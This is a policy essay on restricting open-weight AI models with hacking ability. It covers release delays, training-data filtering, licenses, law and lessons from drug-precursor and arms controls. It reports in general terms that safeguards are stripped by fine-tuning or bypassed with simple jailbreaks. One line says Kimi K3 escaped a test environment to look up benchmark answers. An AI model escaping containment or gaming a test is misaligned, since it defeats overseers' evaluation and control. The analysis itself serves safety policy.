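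Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought much of the alarm about open-weight models was exaggerated. His April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* nevertheless calls it "a total blessing" that open-weight models usually arrive 6 to 18 months after hosted ones. He objected to treating Mythos Preview as a reason to stop open-weight development in general. He also guessed that a model of that size would need about 100 high-end chips, costing around $10,000 a day, which would keep it out of most attackers' reach. The estimate turned out to be less reassuring than it sounded, because it assumed a model with 8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many.

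In the autumn, Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had by then been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to lead to more break-ins, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than causing a sudden jump.

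Then came Black October, and on October 30 Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He accepted that Mowshowitz's warning had been fairly reasonable, though he thought the chaos had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products. He also pointed out that to use the exploit from Epoch's experiment, a criminal would have to get Firefox users to visit a malicious website.

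The weakness in Lambert's argument is that GLM-5.3 arrived after nearly five months of repairs. If those repairs kept September quiet, his evidence supports the delay. Mozilla and other large software makers had fixed many serious flaws by then, and their products reach far more people than a typical open-source project. GLM-5.3 was also weaker than Mythos Preview in several tests of exploit building, so it was an imperfect substitute for it. One quiet month is also a short trial, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model.

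However, the slow pace of open-source repairs supports Lambert's side. If maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic reported, and September was still quiet, the repairs may have contributed less to the calm than supporters of the delay believe. Attackers may have had enough easier ways in, such as stolen passwords.

Wiblin's prediction was about criminals or hostile states getting the model in April, so nothing that happened after August could directly test it. The best evidence would come from the October break-ins. If many of the intruders used flaws that stayed open from April to August, the lead was too short or defenders used it badly. The two PHP flaws appear to be examples, since researchers disclosed them only in October. If Mythos had been open in April, attackers might have used it then to find flaws like these, along with many that Mozilla and others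 have since fixed.

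## Restricting open-weight models at and before release

A restricted model gives defenders a lead only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, so the length of the lead depends on the developers of open-weight models. These developers can take steps against misuse, but they have to take almost all of them before publication.

### What publication takes away

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but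 it couldn't have made anyone delete the faulty one.

Publication affects each control differently:

| Control | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Anyone who runs the model can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account bans | Work only where a hosting company runs the model |
| Correction and recall | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
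| Refusal training | Stays in the weights, but others can undo it |
| Leaving out training data | Stays in effect unless further training restores the ability |
| Delayed release | Ends |

Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. Some models hardly need modifying. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits even with its safeguards in place.

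Copies also spread fast. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model had 94,403 downloads by September 2, about a week after Z.ai published it, and a smaller version called Flash had 441,348. Other developers had already made compressed copies that need less hardware, and one set had about 74,500 downloads. Download counts overstate the number of users, because one user may download a model many times, but even a few hundred independent copies would make a recall hopeless. According to The Decoder, AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

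### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill, so that others have less to unlock. Casper and colleagues think this is promising because models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and largest phase of training, and that knowledge is difficult to remove later.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data has had mixed results so far. Several research teams used it to greatly reduce models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one case the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it threw out many harmless documents. But a filter that OpenAI tested on gpt-oss didn't work. Casper and colleagues treat whether filtering would work for hacking as an open question, because the harmful skill is so closely tied to useful ones. Unlike virology, knowledge of how programs fail is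 something a model needs to be an excellent programmer.

Moonshot has now tried this with a leading model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes how the company removed hacking material from the training text for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from the simulated tasks on which the model practiced, while keeping general coding. Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin gives its scores for other models too:

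| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

The filter doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the filter removed only 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth. The rest of the improvement in hacking remained, presumably because it came from better general coding.

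Moonshot hasn't published the test, so outsiders can't tell how hard the tasks are or whether they resemble real attacks. When two models both solve most of a test, the test may be too easy to show the full difference between them. A harder one could show that the filter did much more, or that it did very little. Outside testers can measure the filtered model, but to measure the filter's effect they would also need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot didn't plan to release. One reason to believe Moonshot's figures is that they don't make the filter look very effective.

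It is also unclear how easily someone could restore the missing ability. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so filtering the new training data couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned. The unfiltered version shows that the missing material is enough to reach 90.5%, at least for a company with Moonshot's data, methods and computing power. A criminal gang has none of these, and training gpt-oss narrowly on hacking added little to its ability, but a rival developer or a government might well succeed.

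### A short delay for GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights. Axios reported that the company wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls. The weights came out three days early, on August 25, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

Eleven days is very little time to repair software. Defenders who fix half of their remaining flaws every 60 days would fix 12% of them in that time. Open-source maintainers, who fix roughly half every 260 days, would fix about 3%. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 are critical or high in severity. A maintainer who learned of a serious flaw on the day of the announcement might have had just enough time to write a fix before the weights came out, but many users wouldn't have installed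 it by then.

The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards either. In September, Fasano and colleagues could still get past the model's safeguards most of the time with simple techniques. Z.ai had also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after publication.

Moonshot ordinarily leaves a similar gap between launching a hosted model and publishing its weights. It launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. For K3.1 Pro, the dates were October 23 and November 4. Z.ai's delay was therefore about as long as Moonshot's usual gap, but it was stricter because only selected partners could use GLM-5.3 in the meantime, while anyone could use Moonshot's models through Moonshot's hosted service.

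A hosted period is probably more useful for testing than for patching. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were due, so Moonshot could still have withheld them if the results had been alarming. Testing at this stage can prevent harm only if the developer is willing to cancel the release, and Z.ai had announced its timetable before its partners finished their work.

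### Safeguards that resist modification

Since anyone can retrain a published model, some researchers are trying to make harmful retraining slow and expensive. Casper and colleagues think such methods can achieve no more than this.

The most encouraging results concern biology. O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. They were also far smaller than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the result may not carry over to hacking, which depends less on particular facts.

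A newer approach, modular training, aims to confine a risky ability to a separate part of the model, which the developer can then leave out of a public release. Anthropic has worked on this with the company AE Studio, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls such methods promising. For hacking, modular training is difficult for much the same reason as filtering, because the developer has to separate exploit building from the programming skill it relies on.

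A safeguard that is expensive to remove may still give little protection, because one person can remove it and share the modified model with everyone else. If removal cost $200,000 and 1,000 people used the modified copy (both figures are invented), the cost would be $200 per user. A developer therefore has to consider what the most capable person likely to share a modified model could afford, rather than what a typical criminal could.

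### Licenses and hosting companies

GLM-5.3 is far too large to run on an ordinary computer, so many people will use it through a hosting company, which can monitor and block them much as the provider of a hosted model can. Sites that distribute weights can also take a model down. Casper and colleagues say removal can make a model much less accessible, although nobody can reliably stop people from sharing copies they already have.

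Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 requires a company that sells access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai if the company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months. This covers companies such as Amazon and Microsoft but not small hosts, where a criminal is more likely to find lax monitoring. The Flash version has a standard open-source license with no such condition.

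Licenses are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models even though the license prohibited it. License terms are also unlikely to deter someone who is willing to break into companies. The monitoring standards that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed for all hosts would do more, but a criminal could still use a host in a country without them or run a compressed copy of the model privately.

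### Why hold back when a rival need not?

Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An attacker can pick whichever open-weight model is best at hacking. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the abilities of the models that different developers publish, then:

- ability available to attackers = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Restricting an open-weight model limits attackers only if the model would otherwise have been the most capable one available, and then only by its margin over the next best. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had the highest score, 90.5%. With the filter in place, an attacker can switch to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. The filter therefore lowered the best score available to attackers by 4.8 points, about half as much as it lowered Kimi's own score. This assumes that no other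 open-weight model would have scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Researchers think the hacker who broke into more than 100 companies in the autumn also used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

Moonshot seems to reason similarly. It says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which leaves it free to match what others have already released. If every developer followed this rule, open-weight models would stop getting better at hacking. But a single developer can raise the limit for everyone, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

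Moonshot also had little business to lose from restraint, because its customers mainly pay for coding and the filtered model remained very good at that. Restraint could also have helped the company respond to criticism and government pressure. Kimi K3 had drawn criticism in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. The White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and "Entity List designations" were "on the table". (American companies need a license to export to a firm on the Entity List.) China had also proposed its own controls on AI hacking tools a week before the launch. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid adding to attackers' abilities, and there is no public evidence about how much the other considerations mattered.

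*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that competitive and geopolitical pressures discourage a single developer from holding back. The Chinese cases suggest that political pressure may sometimes encourage restraint instead. They also show that developers will take precautions voluntarily when they lose little by doing so. Z.ai accepted an eleven-day delay, and Moonshot gave up some hacking skill that few customers were paying for. Neither company has permanently withheld a strong model because of its hacking ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

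### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because monitoring a published model is difficult, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on the model.

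The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to recall an open-weight model could remove the official copy and deter respectable companies from using the model, but it would not remove private copies.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 introduced the designation "covered frontier model". The order apparently didn't settle how to handle published weights, since Axios reported in mid-August that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. Zhang, also writing in June, found that governments recognized restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards available but had no clear mechanism for deciding when to do so. California requires the largest developers to publicly disclose how they manage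 serious risks, but this requirement doesn't prevent them from releasing a model.

The American government can act quickly against a hosted model, as its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. It has less power over a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. Sanctions could drive away some of Moonshot's customers and make chips harder for it to get, which might slow its next model, but they wouldn't remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

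China's draft export controls of October 2026 deal with hacking more directly. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. However, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft also does not cover foreigners' access to Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

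GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would therefore probably be exempt, because their weights are already public. The rules could matter more for their successors. Their effect would depend largely on whether Chinese officials treat a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws as a vulnerability tool, and on how demanding the simplified licensing is in practice. A strict reading could let the Chinese government block the most capable open-weight releases, a power no Western government currently has over Chinese developers.

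### The dispute of July 2026

In July, reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) said the two companies shared a position that put them at odds with researchers and startups. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, indicated to journalists the next day that he didn't support a ban, according to Fortune (2026).

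On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on X. Its more than 200 signatories include Google, Meta, Hugging Face and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban because defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and because many independent researchers can examine an open model and improve its safeguards. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

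Amodei answered on July 27 that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the signatories mainly about who benefits from wide access. He thought it was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and he thought testing before release should settle the question.

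Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, cloud companies rent them out, and Anthropic would benefit if rules made it harder for its open-weight competitors to release models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible but agrees that restrictions might favor large AI companies. It adds that restrictions wouldn't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers.

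Neither side wanted a ban, so their positions are closer than the argument made them look. They differ over when the government should step in. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before anyone has been harmed. Amodei has the stronger case here because a developer who wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later, but can't take back a model once it is published. By the time harm has been demonstrated, copies will have spread widely.

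Mandatory testing has problems of its own. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A model that passes might also become dangerous with later training. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If nobody may publish it, testing becomes a ban on the most capable open-weight models. Amodei also admits that the tests would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons. That is plausible for biological weapons, but governments that hack each other have less reason to agree on tests for hacking.

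Amodei's main example of attackers having the advantage is also biological. A virus might spread quickly, while a defense against it takes years. The example is less convincing for software, where a company can sometimes ship a fix within days. But many users install fixes late or never, so the signatories can't assume that defenders will benefit more either.

### Defenders who have only open models

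The letter is strongest on defenders whom the vetted programs don't reach. An independent penetration tester can't apply for Daybreak Red, and some countries aren't covered by Daybreak at all. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 because hosted models refused to analyze an attack in progress. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticize the release of GLM-5.3, acknowledge that its abilities can help people secure their systems.

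These defenders benefit because an open-weight release cannot be reversed. In June the US government cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 within days of its release, but no government or company could cut off a foreign hospital that had already downloaded GLM-5.2. The hospital can also keep its patients' data and its list of unfixed flaws on its own machines. Small defenders without the hardware or staff to run a large model would still depend on a hosting company.

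Defenders don't all need the same abilities, which is an argument for filtering a model rather than withholding it. Penetration testers need to build exploits, but people who review code or analyze logs can do without much of that skill. Moonshot says open-weight models can help organizations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. But its published figures combine finding and exploiting flaws, so they don't show whether the filter mainly made the model worse at exploiting flaws or also made it worse at finding the ones those organizations need to fix.

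## Lessons from controls on drug and explosives precursors

Long before AI, governments began controlling precursors, the chemicals needed to make illegal drugs and homemade bombs, to prevent misuse. Most precursors also have lawful uses. One used to make methamphetamine, for example, is a common ingredient of cold medicine. Regulators therefore have much the same problem as AI developers, because lawful and criminal customers want the same product. Researchers have studied precursor controls for more than twenty years, so the evidence about when they work, and for how long, is much better than the evidence for AI safeguards.

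### How precursor controls work

A government starts by listing the chemicals it wants to control, as the Chemical Weapons Convention also does. It then sets rules for the people who sell and buy them. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, describes 26 regulations from the United States, Canada and Mexico. The main kinds are:

- Registration and records. Wholesalers register with the authorities, keep records of their sales, and report losses and questionable deals. Under an American law of 1989, they also had to give 15 days' notice of large imports and exports, which officials could stop.
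- Licenses and declarations. Canada licensed distributors and made some buyers declare what they would use a chemical for.
- Limits on shops. Pharmacies keep certain medicines behind the counter, limit how much each customer can buy, ask for photo identification and write down the sale.
- Prescriptions and bans. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription for some cold medicines, and Mexico banned nearly all use of two precursors in 2008.

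Precursor controls can reduce harm without stopping every criminal. Drug makers who lose their supply of a chemical have to steal or smuggle it, switch to another chemical or method, or quit. Until they adapt, production falls, the drug's price rises, and people use less of it.

OpenAI's Daybreak program, with its identity checks and monitoring, works much like a license to buy chemicals.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

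In mid-1995, the US government acted against two suppliers of a methamphetamine precursor. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next in California:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% |
| Use among people arrested | Fell 55% |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell 50% |
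| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

The price was back to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within eighteen.

The total benefit depends on the effect's peak and how quickly it fades. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered in a straight line over 18 months, the shortage prevented 0.5 × 0.5 × 18 = 4.5 months' worth of normal admissions. That is a large benefit from acting against two suppliers, but the recovery also shows how fast a market can adapt, even when producers need a physical chemical.

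Cunningham and Liu had already studied hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada after a series of federal rules. Admissions fell by 35% in California after the 1989 rule and by 48% to 71% across the three states after the 1995 rule. They fell sharply again after the 1997 rule. A 1996 rule had no effect, probably because it covered products that large producers rarely used. The effects of the successful rules almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months.

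Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, thought some of these effects might be smaller than they looked. Emergency visits for other drugs also fell by a quarter after 1989, during a major crackdown on cocaine, so the precursor rule may not have caused all of the decline. After the 1997 rule, the price barely rose, and positive drug tests among arrested people fell in only one of five western cities.

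Reuter and Caulkins also saw no price rise in 1995, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia later found that the price had tripled. A four-month spike in California may be hard to see in national figures. The evidence for 1995 is still the strongest, because two research teams found large effects on several measures. But a new federal rule took effect that August, soon after the action against the suppliers. The teams were therefore probably measuring the same shortage, and it is hard to tell how much the rule and the action against suppliers each contributed to it.

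### Why most other rules did less

The fullest review of the evidence is by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* They found 26 studies of 37 measures, of which 14 worked and 23 didn't:

| Target | Measures studied | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Companies diverting chemicals to drug makers | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
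| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |

Precursor controls failed mainly when regulators restricted chemicals that drug makers weren't using, targeted small producers who supplied little of the market, or left producers free to find another source.

Even the count of 14 is generous, because some of the retail rules only reduced the number of illegal laboratories. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) studied the limits that 35 states put on sales of cold medicine between 2004 and 2006. The number of laboratories fell by 36% and domestic production by about a quarter, but the study found no change in price, use or arrests. People apparently bought methamphetamine from elsewhere, mostly Mexico.

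A later study covered by the review estimated that the rules more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that imports removed 62% to 83% of the effect on its price. Under the earlier formula for substitution, only 17% to 38% of the benefit was left. The number of laboratory incidents fell at first but rose again after 2007, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), as people found new ways to buy the medicine and make the drug.

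Acting against a large supplier seems to work better than restricting shoppers. In March 2007, Mexico closed a drug company accused of illegally importing a precursor, and treatment admissions then fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. A prescription rule introduced six months later had no measurable effect, though by then the closure had disrupted the market.

Giommoni and colleagues report that precursor controls had longer effects on heroin (two to five years) and cocaine (up to seven years or more) than on methamphetamine, whose makers can more easily change their methods or move. This fits the idea that controls work for longer when producers have few substitutes. The cocaine results are less certain, however. Giommoni had pointed out a year earlier that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, yet the measured effect of a precursor control appeared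 immediately. Colombia had also changed how it fought the cocaine trade shortly before the control that seemed to work best.

### Explosives precursors in Europe

The European Union regulates explosives precursors mainly through Regulation 2019/1148, adopted after terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, and Manchester and London in 2017. The regulation limits what members of the public can buy and requires companies throughout the supply chain to report suspicious transactions. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), most member countries, including France, Italy and Poland, ban sales of the restricted chemicals to the public. Others, such as Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, allow them with a license. EUbusiness reports that license applicants must pass a security screening that includes a criminal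 background check.

There is little public evidence on whether this has prevented attacks. The Commission was still evaluating the regulation in November 2025. In its consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, it asked how well the rules worked, what they cost, and how serious the threat from alternative chemicals was. It has also begun work on a revision, partly to fix shortcomings.

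The effect would be hard to measure in any case because attacks are rare. Suppose a region averages four bomb attacks a year, each independent of the others. It would have two or fewer in about 24% of years even if nothing had changed, so one such year would be weak evidence that a new rule had halved the number of attacks.

### Fentanyl and the chemicals nobody has listed

Drug producers can get around a list of controlled chemicals by switching to other chemicals. InSight Crime found that makers of methamphetamine and the synthetic opioid fentanyl in Mexico had turned to "pre-precursors", less regulated chemicals from an earlier stage of production. Some suppliers also sell "designer precursors", which chemists create specifically to avoid the rules.

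NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) suggests that the trade has adapted thoroughly. Since 2020, the routes, companies and types of chemical have all changed while the total volume of shipments has stayed roughly stable, so an official who watched only the total would have missed the changes.

There is also evidence that a large disruption of supply is still possible. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, a paper in Science, argues that a major disruption of supply explains much of the fall. The paper describes this disruption as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", according to Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026). Deaths fell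 in Canada too, which makes a purely American explanation less likely. But the paper relies partly on Reddit posts to infer the state of a secret market. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* also lists other proposed causes, including efforts to make drug use safer and the earlier deaths of many of the people most at risk.

Regulators keep adding to their lists. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), announced controls on nine more chemicals from September. In November, two committees of the European Parliament backed rules that would ban designer precursors and make online marketplaces check that sellers have authorization, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). Banning designer precursors does little harm to legitimate businesses because these chemicals often have no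 lawful use. AI regulators don't have this option, since a model that is good at hacking is usually good at ordinary programming too. But they could avoid the delays of updating a list if their rules covered any model that tests above a set level of ability, rather than named models.

### How AI compares

The drug cases suggest that an input is easier to control if it comes from few sellers, has few substitutes, and has lawful users who can put up with the checks. It should also help if the input is physical and gets used up. The drug studies can't test this, because every precursor has both properties, but AI inputs differ in exactly these respects:

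| Condition | Published weights | Requests to a hosted model | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each use consumes it | No | Yes | Yes for computing time, no for chips |
| Physical | No | No, but they pass through the provider's servers | Yes |
| Few sellers | Few developers, but anyone can pass on a copy | Few for the strongest models | Few makers of advanced chips, many companies that rent them out |
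| Few substitutes | No, once several developers publish | Only for the newest abilities | Yes for the largest models, less so for small ones |
| Lawful users can bear checks | Hard to check private users at all | Often, but not always in an emergency | Easier for large customers than for small ones |

Consumption matters because it determines how long an existing stock lasts:

- months until the stock runs out = stock ÷ monthly use

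Once a developer has published a model's weights, they are much harder to control than a precursor. A drug maker who has 30 barrels of a chemical and uses 10 a month runs out in three months, but running GLM-5.3 doesn't use up the downloaded weights. The weights are also free to copy, so each person who downloaded them could supply everyone else.

The comparison with precursors works better before a model's weights are published, because few companies can train a leading model, just as few factories can make ephedrine. Dobkin and colleagues say that making ephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor, requires a complex industrial process. But chemical manufacturers usually want to keep their products away from criminals, or at least to be paid for them, while the developer of an open-weight model intends to give the weights to everyone.

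Requests to a hosted model are more like precursors, because an attacker needs new answers as an operation goes on, and the provider can refuse the next request or close the account. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 spying campaign, the group would have needed other accounts or another model to continue. As with methamphetamine precursors, though, the disruption would have lasted only until the group found a new source. Access to a model can also be stolen, as chemicals can, and suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen access key to attack other organizations.

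Narayanan and Kapoor propose that every hosting company monitor and report misuse. This would work much like the European duty to report suspicious purchases. Companies could also share records, so that an attacker couldn't avoid notice by spreading requests over several providers. Queensland, Australia, tried something similar by linking pharmacies' records of pseudoephedrine sales. Giommoni and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent. One problem was that methamphetamine kept arriving from elsewhere, just as attackers would still have private copies of open-weight models.

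### Rationing computing power

Computing power is the one input that even someone with a private copy of a model still needs. Anyone without enough chips has to rent them, and the rental company could check its customers as a chemical wholesaler does.

Limiting purchases of computing power is difficult because attacks need so little of it. The autumn campaign that broke into more than 100 companies cost an estimated $5,000. An ordinary small business could spend that much on AI, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also affect many lawful customers. Limits on cold medicine missed the large drug producers because they didn't buy from pharmacies, and a limit aimed at large buyers of computing power would similarly miss attackers, who buy little.

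A limit would also affect some attacks more than others. On long attacks, where each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about the same amount *b* to performance, halving the budget reduces performance by:

- b × log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.3b

Rationing would hinder mass campaigns more than a single well-planned intrusion. A determined attacker with one target would lose only part of the benefit of the AI's help, but someone attacking many companies in the same way would have to attack half as many. Rationing wouldn't affect an attacker who owns the chips that run the model.

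Training a leading model takes far more computing power than any of these attacks. Only a few customers buy that much, so checks on them would inconvenience far fewer people. Such checks could slow the arrival of the next open-weight model but would not affect the ones people already have.

### Where the comparison fails

A drug maker needs more precursor for each new batch, but an exploit, even one from a hosted model, can be copied and used on many targets until their owners install the fix. If one attacker gets a working exploit and shares it, blocking everyone else's requests achieves much less. Distillation also weakens control over requests, because people can use a model trained on the hosted model's answers without getting any more answers from the provider.

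The checks also affect lawful users differently. People who can't buy their usual cold medicine put up with a blocked nose or buy another product. When an AI provider turns away a defender, an attack may do more damage, as could have happened at Hugging Face if its staff had not been able to run GLM-5.2. Checks on AI can therefore increase the harm they are meant to prevent, which retail checks on medicine mostly don't do.

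Reuter and Caulkins warned that the costs of a precursor rule may continue long after drug makers have adapted to it, so a rule that is worthwhile at first may not remain so. Similarly, a filter that blocks security work keeps hindering defenders after a comparable open-weight model comes out, but its benefit shrinks. This supports Anthropic's policy of blocking only what other widely available models can't do, as long as the company keeps updating the comparison and accounts for how hard the other models are to use.

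A delay does more good in software than in the drug trade. When the methamphetamine market recovered from the 1995 shortage, hospital admissions returned to nearly their old level. But if users update their software during a delay, the fixes remain after it ends.

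## Lessons from arms control and export control

Precursor rules mostly bind buyers and sellers within one country. Attackers and AI developers work in many countries, so governments that want to control cyber-capable models also have to coordinate with each other. They already do this for weapons through arms control treaties, which limit what states may own or do, and export controls, which limit what companies may send abroad.

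### Banning a list or banning a purpose

A ban can name items or purposes. With a list of banned items, everyone knows exactly what is illegal, but the list leaves out whatever nobody has thought of yet. A ban on a purpose covers new items automatically, but someone has to work out what an item's owner intends to do with it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines the two. Its main ban uses the general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine. The types and quantities held must also fit that purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), explains that this second condition protects against abuse of the first, since owners can lie about their intentions. A company that cleans swimming pools may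 own chlorine, but it would struggle to justify having a thousand times more than its pools could use.

The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look. Companies that handle the listed chemicals above certain amounts have to declare them and may be inspected. But the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the treaty text published by the Parliament of Canada. Chlorine isn't on them, yet Syria broke the ban when its air force dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. The Novichok nerve agents that poisoned people in Salisbury, England, that same year were added to the schedules only in 2020, but using them as a weapon was already illegal. The treaty's definition of a precursor covers a reactant used at any stage of production, according to the text published by the OPCW, the treaty's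 inspection body. So the "designer precursors" that drug makers use to get around a list would not work against this treaty.

A similar ban for hacking would cover every present and future model, but it would add little, because most countries already outlaw breaking into computers with any tool. The test of types and quantities is more useful. It can't work for downloaded weights, since one copy is enough for any purpose, but it could work for requests to a hosted model. Someone whose agents are probing 1,200 unrelated websites, as one hacker's did in the autumn, is very unlikely to be testing their own systems.

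Nuclear control depends much less on judging intentions, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are scarce, and making them takes large, expensive plants. Knowledge of how a bomb works has spread much further than these materials. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons may run civilian reactors, but they have to let inspectors check that no material goes missing.

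Fissile material therefore meets nearly all the conditions that make an input easy to control. Advanced chips come closer to meeting them than published weights do, but the computing power needed for a given level of hacking ability shrinks every year, as Toner pointed out, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays the same.

### Encryption and the problem of foreign supply

The United States has already tried to control the spread of software. For decades it treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, because encryption that foreigners could buy was encryption that American spies might not be able to break. In the 1990s, companies could usually export mass-market software only if it used short keys, often 40 bits long. Their American customers could have 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

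- 40-bit keys: 2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion
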